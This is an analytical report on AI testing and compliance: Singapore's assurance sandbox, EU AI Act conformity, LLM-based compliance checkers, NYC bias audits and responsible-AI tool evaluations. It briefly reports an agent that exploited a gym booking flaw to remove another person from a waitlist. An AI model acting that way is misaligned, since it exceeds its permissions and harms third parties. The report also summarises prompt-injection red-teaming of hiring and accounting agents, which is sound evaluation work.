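The pilot's permanent successor began in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Despite its name, the sandbox has no special software environment. It introduces deployers to testers, who work in their own or the deployer's systems and publish a case study. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay confidential, participants can exclude regulators, and nobody receives a certificate for the application. Deployers choose a tester after commercial discussions. Testers may use the exercise to win paid work, and those who hope to do so have some reason to soften their public criticism of the deployer.

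By May 2026, the programme had tested 30 applications, including the 17 from the pilot, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The 13 new applications included another from Changi General Hospital, a chatbot that lets junior doctors look up guidance on diagnosis, treatment and doses.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) now also gives testers a common starting point. This voluntary guide, informed by the pilot and by feedback from more than 60 companies, covers inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks through prompts. Uses differ too much for a universal pass mark, so each organisation sets its own threshold before testing, and a careless one can make the test too easy.

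The guide recommends testing the application's output first and then its components, particularly if the output is poor. In high-stakes uses, it seems worth checking the components in some successful cases too, since a misreading can still lead to the right advice, as it did at Changi.

### Testing agents

An AI agent can reach the right result by unacceptable means. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, describes an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class. It exploited a flaw in the gym's software to remove another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got into the class could have counted this as a success.

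In October 2026, Singapore's regulator released a second starter kit, for agents, after consulting more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI. It covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, which decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting.

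Outside testers had already begun examining agents. AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* describes a product that scores job applications and interviews candidates by chat, with no human in the loop during the interview. The testing firm Asenion attacked the interviewer with prompts, had an AI judge mark each reply, and let people overrule the judge. Asenion stopped at the first successful attack in each risk category and rated that risk high. If no attack worked, it continued until it was 95% confident that the failure rate was 1% or less, which takes about 300 attempts without a success. This is an efficient way to decide whether a product is ready, but it doesn't measure how often attacks work, because a success on the second attempt gets the same rating as one on the 250th.

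The product's makers had not designed it for outside testing. Candidates reached the interviewer through a login, and there was no separate connection for test software, so the two companies had to write one. They spent about 70 of their roughly 220 hours on configuration and connecting their systems. The interviewer's replies also depended on what a candidate had said earlier, which made it hard to repeat a test from the same starting point.

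Memory creates a similar difficulty across separate tasks. Earlybird's accounting agents remember how they classified past transactions, so a forged invoice could in principle affect how they treat later ones. Knovel Engineering tested them with about 100 financial documents, some blurred or rotated and some containing malicious instructions. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*, the agents performed reliably and individual malicious documents did not affect later work. Further tests of the memory "highlighted the importance" of safeguards, which could mean either that the tests found a weakness or that the safeguards are a precaution. The case study gives no error rates, so its conclusion that such systems have reached "strong operational maturity" is hard to assess.

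The published account of a test at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore gives more detail about what went wrong. The university's medical school uses a voicebot that plays a patient so that students can practise taking a history. Knovel asked it the same 29 clinical questions in warm, neutral and curt voices, in English and Chinese. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* reports that the tone did not change the simulated patient's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for software meant to teach empathy, and a test of medical facts alone would not have revealed it. After the developers made changes, the voicebot resisted malicious instructions better, but its handling of the two languages became unstable, which retesting only the original faults would have missed.

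These tests took more work than the one at Changi:

| Application | Main test material | Deployer's effort | Tester's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries, 2025 | About 100 reports | About 30 hours for both teams together | Included in the 30 hours |
| Hiring agents, 2026 | Attacks and invented CVs | About 100 hours | About 120 hours |
| Accounting agents, 2026 | About 100 documents | 3 days | 25 days |
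| Medical voicebot, 2026 | Spoken questions and attacks | About 1 week | 30 days |

Many pairs in the original pilot needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds. The table is too small to establish a trend, and firms may count their time differently. But replaying whole conversations and checking what a system remembers clearly adds work. A company that updates its product every month could not easily repeat 30 days of largely manual testing each time. Building in a way to run tests from the start and automating the checks that don't need human judgement would both reduce the work.

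### Accrediting the testers

Customers also need a way to tell competent testers from poor ones. In October 2026, the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Four of them had taken part in the pilot, as had the wider PwC firm. The assessment covers a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free, lasts a year and applies only to specific kinds of testing.

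Accreditation provides little information about any particular product. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that an assessment does not guarantee safety and does not cover later changes to the application. Comparable results would require more uniform methods, since UK AISI noted in its work on agents that small changes in method can greatly affect test results. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced a proposed international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which could reduce some of these differences in method.

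A common method would still not show how well a firm finds faults. The foundation could test that directly when accreditations come up for renewal, by giving every firm the same application with faults planted in it and counting how many each one finds.

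## Checking whether a system complies with the law

An accredited testing firm can measure how often a company's product fails, but it can't tell the company whether selling the product is legal. In the European Union, that depends largely on the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems and transparency rules for some others, such as chatbots, but no specific rules for most of the rest. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must work out which rules apply, meet them, and show that it has done so.

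### From classification to the CE marking

A provider first checks whether the Act covers its product. The Act does not cover purely military systems, for example, or software that only follows fixed rules. The provider then makes sure the system does not involve a banned practice and works out whether it is high-risk.

A system is usually high-risk if it serves a purpose on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), which includes hiring, credit scoring, exam monitoring and the dispatch of emergency services. The AI interviewer that Asenion tested in Singapore would fall under this list if its makers sold it in Europe. Providers can claim an exemption for a system that does only a minor task, such as putting CVs into a standard format, but not for one that profiles people. Providers that claim the exemption still have to document their reasoning and register the system.

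A system is also high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check, or a safety component of such a product. Changi General Hospital's application recommends when patients should return, so in Europe it would probably count as a medical device and be high-risk for that reason.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks (Article 9), control the quality of its data (Article 10), describe its purpose, design and tests in technical documentation (Article 11), and ensure that it keeps logs (Article 12). The system must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, but the Act does not specify the thresholds. Two credit-scoring companies could therefore set very different limits on wrong refusals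 and both claim to comply.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that human overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch, although trials show that people who are free to override a system often miss its errors.

The last step before sale is conformity assessment, in which someone checks the system and its documentation against the requirements. For most uses on the Annex III list, the provider does this itself. Some biometric systems need an outside organisation called a notified body, and regulated products follow the procedure in the safety law that covers them. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. If the provider later modifies the system substantially, the system needs a new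 assessment.

| | Sensitive use on the Annex III list | AI in a regulated product |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Credit scoring | Medical device |
| Who assesses conformity | Usually the provider | Depends on the product's safety law, often a notified body |
| Original start of duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Current start of duties | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The current dates come from an amendment that took effect in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises the amendment. The amendment itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for changing the Act. A harmonised standard would turn a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" into specific steps, and a provider that followed it could presume that its system complied. Without one, each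 provider has to argue from the Act's general wording that its system complies. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These may help with classification but will not specify how accurate a high-risk system has to be.

Providers may also need more outside assessors. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, the amendment allows notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices to assess the AI in them. This period ends about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, so these bodies will presumably need a separate designation under the AI Act to continue assessing AI.

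A provider can try out a system before finishing all this. In an AI regulatory sandbox, the provider develops and tests the system under an authority's supervision, following a plan they have both agreed on. The Act also allows tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The people affected generally have to consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The amendment extended this option beyond the Annex III uses to AI in regulated products. A hospital could use such a test to see whether clinicians notice errors planted in the system's summaries.

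### Practitioners classifying their own systems

Every later step depends on the provider first classifying its system correctly. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) observed how staff at a company with more than 100,000 employees classified AI systems. They turned the Act's rules into an online questionnaire that led users to a risk category, and two legal experts checked its logic. In the first phase, 11 people classified AI systems from their own work while researchers watched. In the second, 67 people used the questionnaire alone while software recorded their clicks.

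When answering the questions about banned practices, several participants in the study considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, which often led to a wrong classification. Others struggled with the definitions of an AI system, a "safety component" and "direct interaction" with a person. People who were unsure sometimes chose an answer anyway, and the finished questionnaire would then show a clear risk category with no sign that one of the answers behind it was a guess. The study does not report how many people reached the right answer, so it cannot show whether staff can classify systems reliably.

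The hardest question was whether any of about 20 EU product laws required an outside body to check the system. Of the 21 people who reported difficulty with particular questions in the second phase, nine named this one. Answering it takes detailed knowledge of each law, which an engineer is unlikely to have.

The 2026 amendment should clarify the term "safety component", which now covers only systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. One participant's system adjusted heating and ventilation for comfort, and the new wording would probably exclude it. Another detected fights in live video from trains, which looks more like a safety purpose. But the provider declares the purpose, and it has an interest in describing a borderline system as a convenience.

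The questionnaire also offered definitions, worked examples, links to the legal text and an expert to contact. People opened the definitions and examples most often. Only six of the 67 asked for the expert's details, yet participants rated the availability of an expert most helpful. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that such support can significantly improve classification, but clicks and opinions are weak evidence for that, and nobody used a version without the support for comparison. Among people in the first group who answered a follow-up survey, only half felt confident using the questionnaire by themselves.

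In a stronger test, all participants would get the same descriptions of systems, and a random half would also get guidance. Researchers would then compare both groups' answers with lawyers' answers. They would also have to measure how much the lawyers agreed with each other.

### AI models as compliance assessors

A conformity assessment can take up to two and a half days and cost up to €7,500 per system, according to estimates cited in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), so companies are interested in having language models do part of the lawyers' work. To test how well models do it, Marino, Hunter and colleagues needed documentation with trustworthy labels. Hardly any real documentation is public, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write some.

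The model first invented systems for eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring and job hiring. For each system and each of five articles of the Act, it then wrote instructions on whether and how the system should break that article. Finally, it followed these instructions to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation, a third of them meant to comply.

Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how plausible the excerpts were as real documentation, and the median score was 4 out of 5.

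The experts' agreement on compliance was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. This measure is related to kappa and can count close scores as partial agreement. Part of the disagreement came from two people who were consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them. In the worst case, three experts scored the same excerpt about managing the risks of a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act, so no authority could settle who was right.

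Marino and colleagues then gave ten AI models the same task and compared their scores with the experts' median. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts (94%). Gemini did much better than an assessor would by answering 3 every time, which would come within one point of 54% of the individual expert scores. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

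This does not mean that Gemini was more reliable than the lawyers, because the median of three scores varies less than any one person's score and is therefore easier to agree with. The test by Calderon and colleagues would be a more direct way to check this, since it compares a model with each human rater in turn.

Some of the models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. GPT-4o's scores were almost half a point too high on average, although it ranked the excerpts nearly as well as Gemini did (a correlation of 0.84 with the experts, against 0.86). A company could safely use a model like GPT-4o to decide which documents a lawyer should read first, but not to decide which ones pass. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but matched the experts less well on every other measure.

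The excerpts probably also made the task easier than a real assessment. Many contained a violation that a model had inserted on instruction, while a real provider may leave out the awkward facts. Compliance professionals interviewed by Marino and colleagues said that real assessments often involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators.

More fundamentally, judging a document does not test the system it describes. An excerpt might describe a clerk who can overrule every credit score. Lawyers and models could all judge that this satisfies Article 14 without establishing whether the clerk ever notices a wrong score. Nobody could have checked this in *AIReg-Bench*, because the systems did not exist.

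### Checking one system against several laws

A company that sells in several countries has to repeat this work for each country's rules. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that uses a language model to check one description of a system against several laws at once. The user fills in a 23-section form on topics such as intended use, data, known risks and human oversight. The tool divides each law into articles and skips any pairing of a form section with an unrelated article. A model (Claude Sonnet 4 in the study) then scores each remaining pair from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (critical violation). The user sees a colour-coded chart of the problems and a list of suggested fixes.

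The tool covered the AI Act, the EU's data protection law, laws from California and Colorado, and a Canadian bill that never became law. A complete check took less than two minutes and cost about $3. Yang and colleagues had three lawyers rate 324 pairs to test how good the scores were. Each lawyer took 8.7 hours on average and was paid $50 an hour, or about $435.

PASTA's violation scores were within one point of the lawyers' median for 94% of the pairs, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because most of the violations seem to have been minor or absent. If 90% of the pairs deserved a 0 or a 1, a tool that always answered 0 would be within one point at least 90% of the time. The correlation with the lawyers' scores, 0.63, is more informative and suggests a useful but imperfect ranking.

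PASTA also tended to underrate severe violations. In a compliance check, this is more dangerous than overrating, although Yang and colleagues call the pattern conservative. A lawyer might never see a serious violation that received a mild score, whereas a false alarm only takes up some of the lawyer's time.

In a separate study, 12 people who build AI systems, mostly in research settings, used PASTA on their own projects. They took 28 minutes on average to fill in the form and rated the tool's usability at 73.5 out of 100, a little above the usual benchmark of 68. Half discovered obligations they had not considered. Five of the seven who described themselves as somewhat familiar with AI rules had overlooked major ones.

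The study measured what participants learned and how they felt about the tool, but not whether they improved their systems. One participant said that if PASTA flagged something, they might just remove it from the documentation. Evaluators could measure how much this would improve the score by submitting two descriptions of the same system, one that mentions a problem and one that omits it, and comparing the results.

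### What common benchmarks leave out

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models must assess "systemic risks", meaning severe harms on a European scale. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this and lists model capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do).

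In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this list familiar benchmarks cover. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities each question tests. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts (kappa 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities).

| What the Code of Practice lists | Questions that test it |
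|---|---|
| Tendency to invent facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Even the large numbers overstate the coverage. Most of the questions about inventing facts come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the judge treated a wrong answer to these as an invented fact. A low score could mean either that the model lacks knowledge or that it makes things up.

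The zeros do not show that developers fail to test for these dangers in other ways. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, which have some bearing on whether a model could do AI research. They also left out specialised tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. And a multiple-choice question is a poor way to find out whether a model would evade oversight, because that requires watching it act. The study therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that a developer cannot meet its duty to assess systemic risk by reporting scores on these six benchmarks.

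### New York's audits of hiring software

Europe's duties for high-risk AI systems have not taken effect, so evidence about enforcement has to come from elsewhere. New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its law on hiring software, since July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such software only if the software has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The audits report impact ratios, as did the Singapore test of a candidate-screening tool, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

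In a 2024 study by Wright and others, 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, using software that the law does not cover, or using none at all. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers only software that "substantially" assists a decision, for example because its output counts for more than any other factor. Employers largely decide for themselves whether that describes their software.

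The city's own checks did not resolve this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the city received only two complaints in two years, and that when the auditors tested the complaints line, only three of their 12 calls reached the right place.

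Having only two complaints is therefore poor evidence that the software treated people fairly, especially as some candidates who tried to complain may not have got through. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reproduced on the blog 100percentbronx (2025), officials had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

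### Trustworthiness or paperwork

Critics suspect that compliance checks mostly measure how well a company writes documents. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who work with AI in industry. Eleven complained that compliance relied too much on good faith and assumptions, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off. These are the opinions of a small group from the researchers' own professional networks. New York offers stronger evidence. State auditors there compared official findings with their own and found that the official ones had missed most of the problems.

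An audit can be honest and still measure the wrong thing. Software that picked candidates at random would, with enough candidates, have an impact ratio close to 1 for every group. It would do very well in a New York bias audit even though it would be useless for finding people who can do the job. It would not count as trustworthy under NIST's account, which requires an AI system to be valid and reliable first.

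Documents also go out of date. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that modern systems change too fast for people to assess, so software will have to check compliance continuously and repair what it can. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a long series of small updates might never trigger one. Marino and Lane acknowledge that the software may pass a system that breaks the law if it does not receive all the relevant facts. Someone also still has to make sure that the information it receives is true.

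The best argument for paperwork is that it changes what people notice. Filling in PASTA's form led one participant to check their code and documentation for gaps before the tool had assessed anything. Records also give outsiders something to check. New York's officials struggled most where employers had published nothing, which supports requiring more disclosure. Besides descriptions, the AI Act requires providers to test their systems, keep logs and build in a way to stop them.

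Both sides have a point, because a document can contain either a promise or a measurement. Suppose two hospitals each write in their files that a clinician reviews every AI summary. Clinicians catch 60% of planted errors at one hospital and 5% at the other. The statement is true of both, so a lawyer or an AI model who read only that statement would have to give them the same score. If each hospital also had to report its catch rate and how it was measured, the difference would be obvious.

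Much of this dispute may therefore depend on what Europe's missing standards require. A conformity assessment will contain real evidence about the system if providers must report measured results, such as error rates for different groups of people or the share of errors that overseers catch. If providers only have to describe their procedures, the critics will mostly be right. Nobody has yet compared the harm done by systems that passed such an assessment with that done by similar systems that did not, and for Europe's high-risk systems that comparison cannot begin before December 2027.

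## Do trustworthy-AI tools work?

A company that had to comply with Europe's rules or wanted a fairer product could choose from 938 trustworthy-AI tools in the OECD's catalogue on 17 July 2025. Twenty-four of them were trust or quality marks, which are labels for AI systems that meet certain criteria. Papademas and colleagues found that transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Tools for explainability, digital security and environmental impact were much scarcer, as were courses and other educational tools. Most of the marks apply when someone tests or monitors a finished system. Few cover design or data collection, the stages when faults are usually cheaper to fix.

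Papademas and colleagues suspect that developers have built tools for the problems that are easiest to measure or attract the most demand. Their study counts the OECD's own labels and does not test any of the tools, so a listing in the catalogue is not evidence that a tool works. Buyers also can't assume that anyone still maintains it. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) examined 62 open-source fairness projects and found that only 20 were actively maintained. An abandoned tool may still calculate a ratio correctly, but nobody will fix its bugs or adapt it to newer kinds of model.

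### What evaluators have measured

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined how people had evaluated such tools. They began with 243 tools, removed those that were unavailable or did not fit their definition, and chose 27 of the remaining 145 to cover a wide range of types, makers and stages of development. They then read 37 publications about these tools.

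Most of the evaluations were small usability studies in which researchers watched people try a tool, interviewed them or ran a workshop. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, and none offered much evidence of it. Two examined the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. A third credited its guide with societal impact. The fourth noted that measures of user experience capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

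The typical set-up also left out much of what happens at work. One person, often from the researchers' own company or network, tried the tool alone on a public dataset, such as records from the 1994 US census. A data scientist who finds a bias in such a session only has to report it, while in her job she might have to persuade a manager to delay a launch. Berman and colleagues therefore distinguish efficacy (whether a tool can work in ideal conditions) from effectiveness (whether it makes a difference in practice).

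Usability can conflict with effectiveness. One evaluation in the sample compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation saved effort but might leave users understanding less, because they explored less. Many of these tools are meant to interrupt people's habits, yet evaluators often judged them by how well they fit existing routines.

The sample was not meant to be representative, and the search ended in December 2022. The search also covered only public documents, so companies may have run better tests in private. A newer review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that use of the tools has changed more than published research has. It covers 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, many participants had never heard of the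 tools researchers showed them. Since 2023, studies have described people using fairness and explanation toolkits in their daily work and adapting checklists to suit it. Some said Google's guidebook for designing AI products had alerted them to risks to customers they had overlooked.

These accounts are encouraging, but they are mostly people's own impressions. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues left out research that did not involve people in industry, so they may have missed some experiments on tools. They also found more than 120 papers reporting that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. At such companies, a good tool may find faults that nobody has time to fix.

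### Australia's pilot

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published an unusually full account of people testing an assessment tool on their own projects. From September to November 2024, staff at 21 government agencies volunteered to test a draft AI impact assessment with 11 sections. In the first three, staff describe the project's purpose and expected benefits and rate its risks. If every risk is low, a senior official can approve the project and the assessment ends. Otherwise, staff complete the other eight sections, which cover topics such as fairness, privacy and human intervention, and obtain a legal review.

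According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, the agencies reported 43 assessments. Of these, 22 ended after section three, 14 went further, and the agencies did not specify the type of the other seven. Sixteen agencies returned 23 surveys, some covering several similar projects.

| Survey question | Answers | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Were the questions clear? | 70% gave 4 or 5 out of 5 | Usability |
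| Was the guidance helpful? | 87% gave 4 or 5 out of 5 | Usability |
| How long did the document take? | 87% needed five working days or less | Usability |
| Was the process useful for ensuring responsible use of AI? | 57% gave 4 out of 5, nobody gave 5 | Opinion about effect |
| Did it help identify risks that existing processes would have missed? | 65% said yes | Opinion about effect |
| Did it help manage risks that existing processes would not have? | 50% said yes | Opinion about effect |
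| Did it lead to any changes in the project? | 41% said yes | Reported effect |

The percentages are based on very few surveys. The agency gives the share that found new risks as 65% in one place and 68% in another, which are consistent with 15 of 23 surveys and 15 of 22. If the total was 22, the 41% reporting changes would be nine surveys, while 11 reported no change.

The pilot is fairly good evidence about usability for simple projects, since most people understood the questions and finished the document within a week. The evidence is much weaker for risky projects. None of the 14 longer assessments had every section filled in during the pilot, and none finished legal review. Legal teams usually needed at least several weeks and wanted to know exactly what they were approving. Only two projects received a high-risk rating. The pilot also ended before any project had changed enough to need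 reassessment, so that step remains untested.

The answers about new risks are harder to interpret because officials had to imagine what their agency's existing process would have found. The programmers in METR's trial got a similar comparison badly wrong. The officials may have been better judges, but no agency ran both processes separately on the same project to check. The extra attention might also have revealed the risks without the form.

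The nine surveys that reported changes are the most direct evidence of an effect. An assessment that changes even a few projects could be worthwhile, particularly if it takes only a few days. But "any changes" could range from a reworded privacy notice to a redesigned system, and the changes may not have been improvements. The pilot was designed to study how assessments were completed, not their content, so it cannot show whether officials found the right risks.

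That matters most in section three, where an official's ratings determine whether the assessment continues. In 43% of the surveys, respondents named the risk assessment when asked whether any sections were particularly challenging. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* explains that the questions were open-ended and covered abstract social, ethical and legal harms. Officials also had to rate the risk that would remain after any safeguards, so they had to judge the safeguards at the same time. Participants said that officials "don't know what they don't know".

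An official who fails to recognise a serious risk can therefore rate the project low and skip the questions most likely to reveal the mistake. The Digital Transformation Agency acknowledges that this may be one reason so few projects went further. A simple test would be to have several officials and experienced assessors rate the same project descriptions, then count how many serious risks the officials rate as low. The agency plans to ask about risk before asking about safeguards, and to use more objective criteria. These changes should make such errors less likely, but measuring by how much would require a test like this.

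When it released the report, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced that the tool provided "a strong foundation" for assessing risks and that an updated version would follow later that year. The pilot supports further development of the tool, but it does not show that projects assessed with the tool are safer than others. That evidence is also missing for the legal checker PASTA and for Z-Inspection.

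### Misread explanations and fairness scores

Technical tools produce numbers and charts, which may look more objective than an official's risk rating. Someone still has to interpret them. One popular explanation method, SHAP, divides a model's prediction among the facts it used:

prediction = average prediction + sum of the contributions of each fact

Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 60% chance of repaying a loan. For one applicant, a good income adds 10 points and missed payments subtract 25, so the prediction is 45%. This explanation describes how the model reached 45%, but it does not show whether the payments were missed or whether a person with this history is likely to default.

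People who build models can overlook that difference. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which data scientists trusted charts from explanation tools without fully understanding them. Some used the charts to explain away suspicious behaviour by the model instead of investigating it. Several studies from 2023 to 2025 found similar misreadings, so familiarity with the tools has not solved the problem. In one evaluation that Berman and colleagues reviewed, almost half of the participants could not correctly interpret the model's behaviour from the tool alone.

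Fairness toolkits cause similar trouble. In a 2022 study by Deng and others, participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column for each person's sex. This often fails because other columns carry much of the same information. If most part-time workers in the data are women, for example, a model that penalises part-time work will still penalise women. Deleting the column also makes the bias harder to detect, because the team can no longer compare the results for men and women.

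In a 2023 study by Balayn and others, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to justify the model. This can easily mislead. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women would repay it. The bank approves 48 of those men, 24 of those women and nobody else. The model passes a measure that compares approval rates among people who would repay, since the rate is 80% for both men and women, but fails one that compares all applicants, since the bank approves 48% of men and 24% of women.

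| | Men | Women | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | Equal |
| Approved, of all applicants | 48 of 100 (48%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | Ratio of 0.50 |

The bank passes a test of "equal opportunity", which compares only people who would repay, but fails badly on the impact ratio, which New York's bias audits use. No software can determine which of the two matters more, because that depends on the purpose of the loans and on why fewer women would repay. IBM's AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70 measures, according to Mim, so a team that runs them all will probably find several that its model passes.

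Most of this research concerns models that predict a number or a category. Chatbots may be even harder to assess, since Deng and colleagues found that practitioners struggle to say what a fair answer is when a system can produce almost any text. The usual proposals are better training and tools tailored to a particular job. Nineteen of the 161 studies proposed tailored tools or procedures, often designed with their future users. People praised some of these as easier to act on, which is again evidence of usability. To show that a new design prevents misreadings, researchers would have to give people a model with a known defect and see whether fewer of them approve it when they use that design.

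### Unsuitable methods in official guidance

A tool can also mislead users who follow it correctly, if it recommends a poor method. In *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, looked for this problem in 18 tools published or used by governments and international bodies. According to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, 38% of them, or about seven, contained "faulty fixes".

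That headline is harsher than the finding behind it, because the 38% includes all tools that "either mention, recommend, or incorporate" one of three problematic measures, according to the review's wording as quoted in Biometric Update's *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard setting*. A guide that mentions a method in passing is counted the same as one that directs every agency to use it, though it does less harm. The review also examined only the tools' contents, so it doesn't show how people used them.

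The criticism of the methods themselves is more persuasive. IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* criticizes the American four-fifths rule and two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. Six of the 18 tools mentioned SHAP or LIME. SHAP and LIME are typically used to explain a single decision, so they are a weak basis for judging a whole system.

The four-fifths rule comes from American employment law and treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. It is easy to automate, which helps explain why it has spread to other countries and purposes. But the result can depend on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 99% of men and 96% of women, the ratio is 0.97 and the lender passes. Yet it refuses 1% of men and 4% of women, so a woman is four times as likely to be turned down. In a small group, one person can also change the result.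 An employer that hires three of ten men and two of ten women has a ratio of 0.67 and fails, but hiring one more woman would bring the ratio to 1.

VentureBeat also notes that Microsoft, IBM and Google developed or distributed some of the techniques, and that they build many of the AI systems the techniques measure. This is a good reason for a government to have someone outside these companies check a method before recommending it. The techniques may still be sound, and these companies have much of the relevant expertise.

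Even a sound tool may leave the hardest decision to its users. Chile's government has a template for buying AI systems, but the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools* reports that officials were unsure how to weigh a supplier's price against the risk of discrimination. With a more accurate fairness measure, they would still have to decide how much extra to pay for a fairer system.

### Two European projects

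The European Union is funding tools that their intended users help to design and test. THEMIS 5.0, a three-year project that began in October 2023, covers healthcare, journalism and ports. Its software is meant to identify what a user cares about, assess an AI system's accuracy, robustness and fairness, and suggest improvements. More than 270 people in eight countries helped to shape it, according to *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, a report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website.

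Ruston McAleer and Borotis report that clinicians wanted to distinguish real medical differences between patient groups from bias in the model. Journalists had noticed that accuracy varied between languages, and port operators worried that systems might favour certain ships or companies. In response, the project is developing a fairness checker that explains a disparity in context instead of only giving a number. It also assesses accuracy for individual outputs, since a model that is right 95% of the time may still be unreliable for a particular patient.

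None of this shows that people make better decisions with the software. In February 2026, the public list of project documents on CORDIS included a plan for evaluating the pilots but no results. The description of that plan mentions user experience and user adoption, so the pilots may show whether people like and use the tools but not whether the tools help them.

The project's main aim is to enable users to judge when an AI system's output is reliable enough to act on. Researchers could test this quite directly by giving clinicians a seeded-error test, like the one for overseers, and showing a random half of them the reliability assessments. Comparing the two groups' hits and false alarms would show whether the assessments help.

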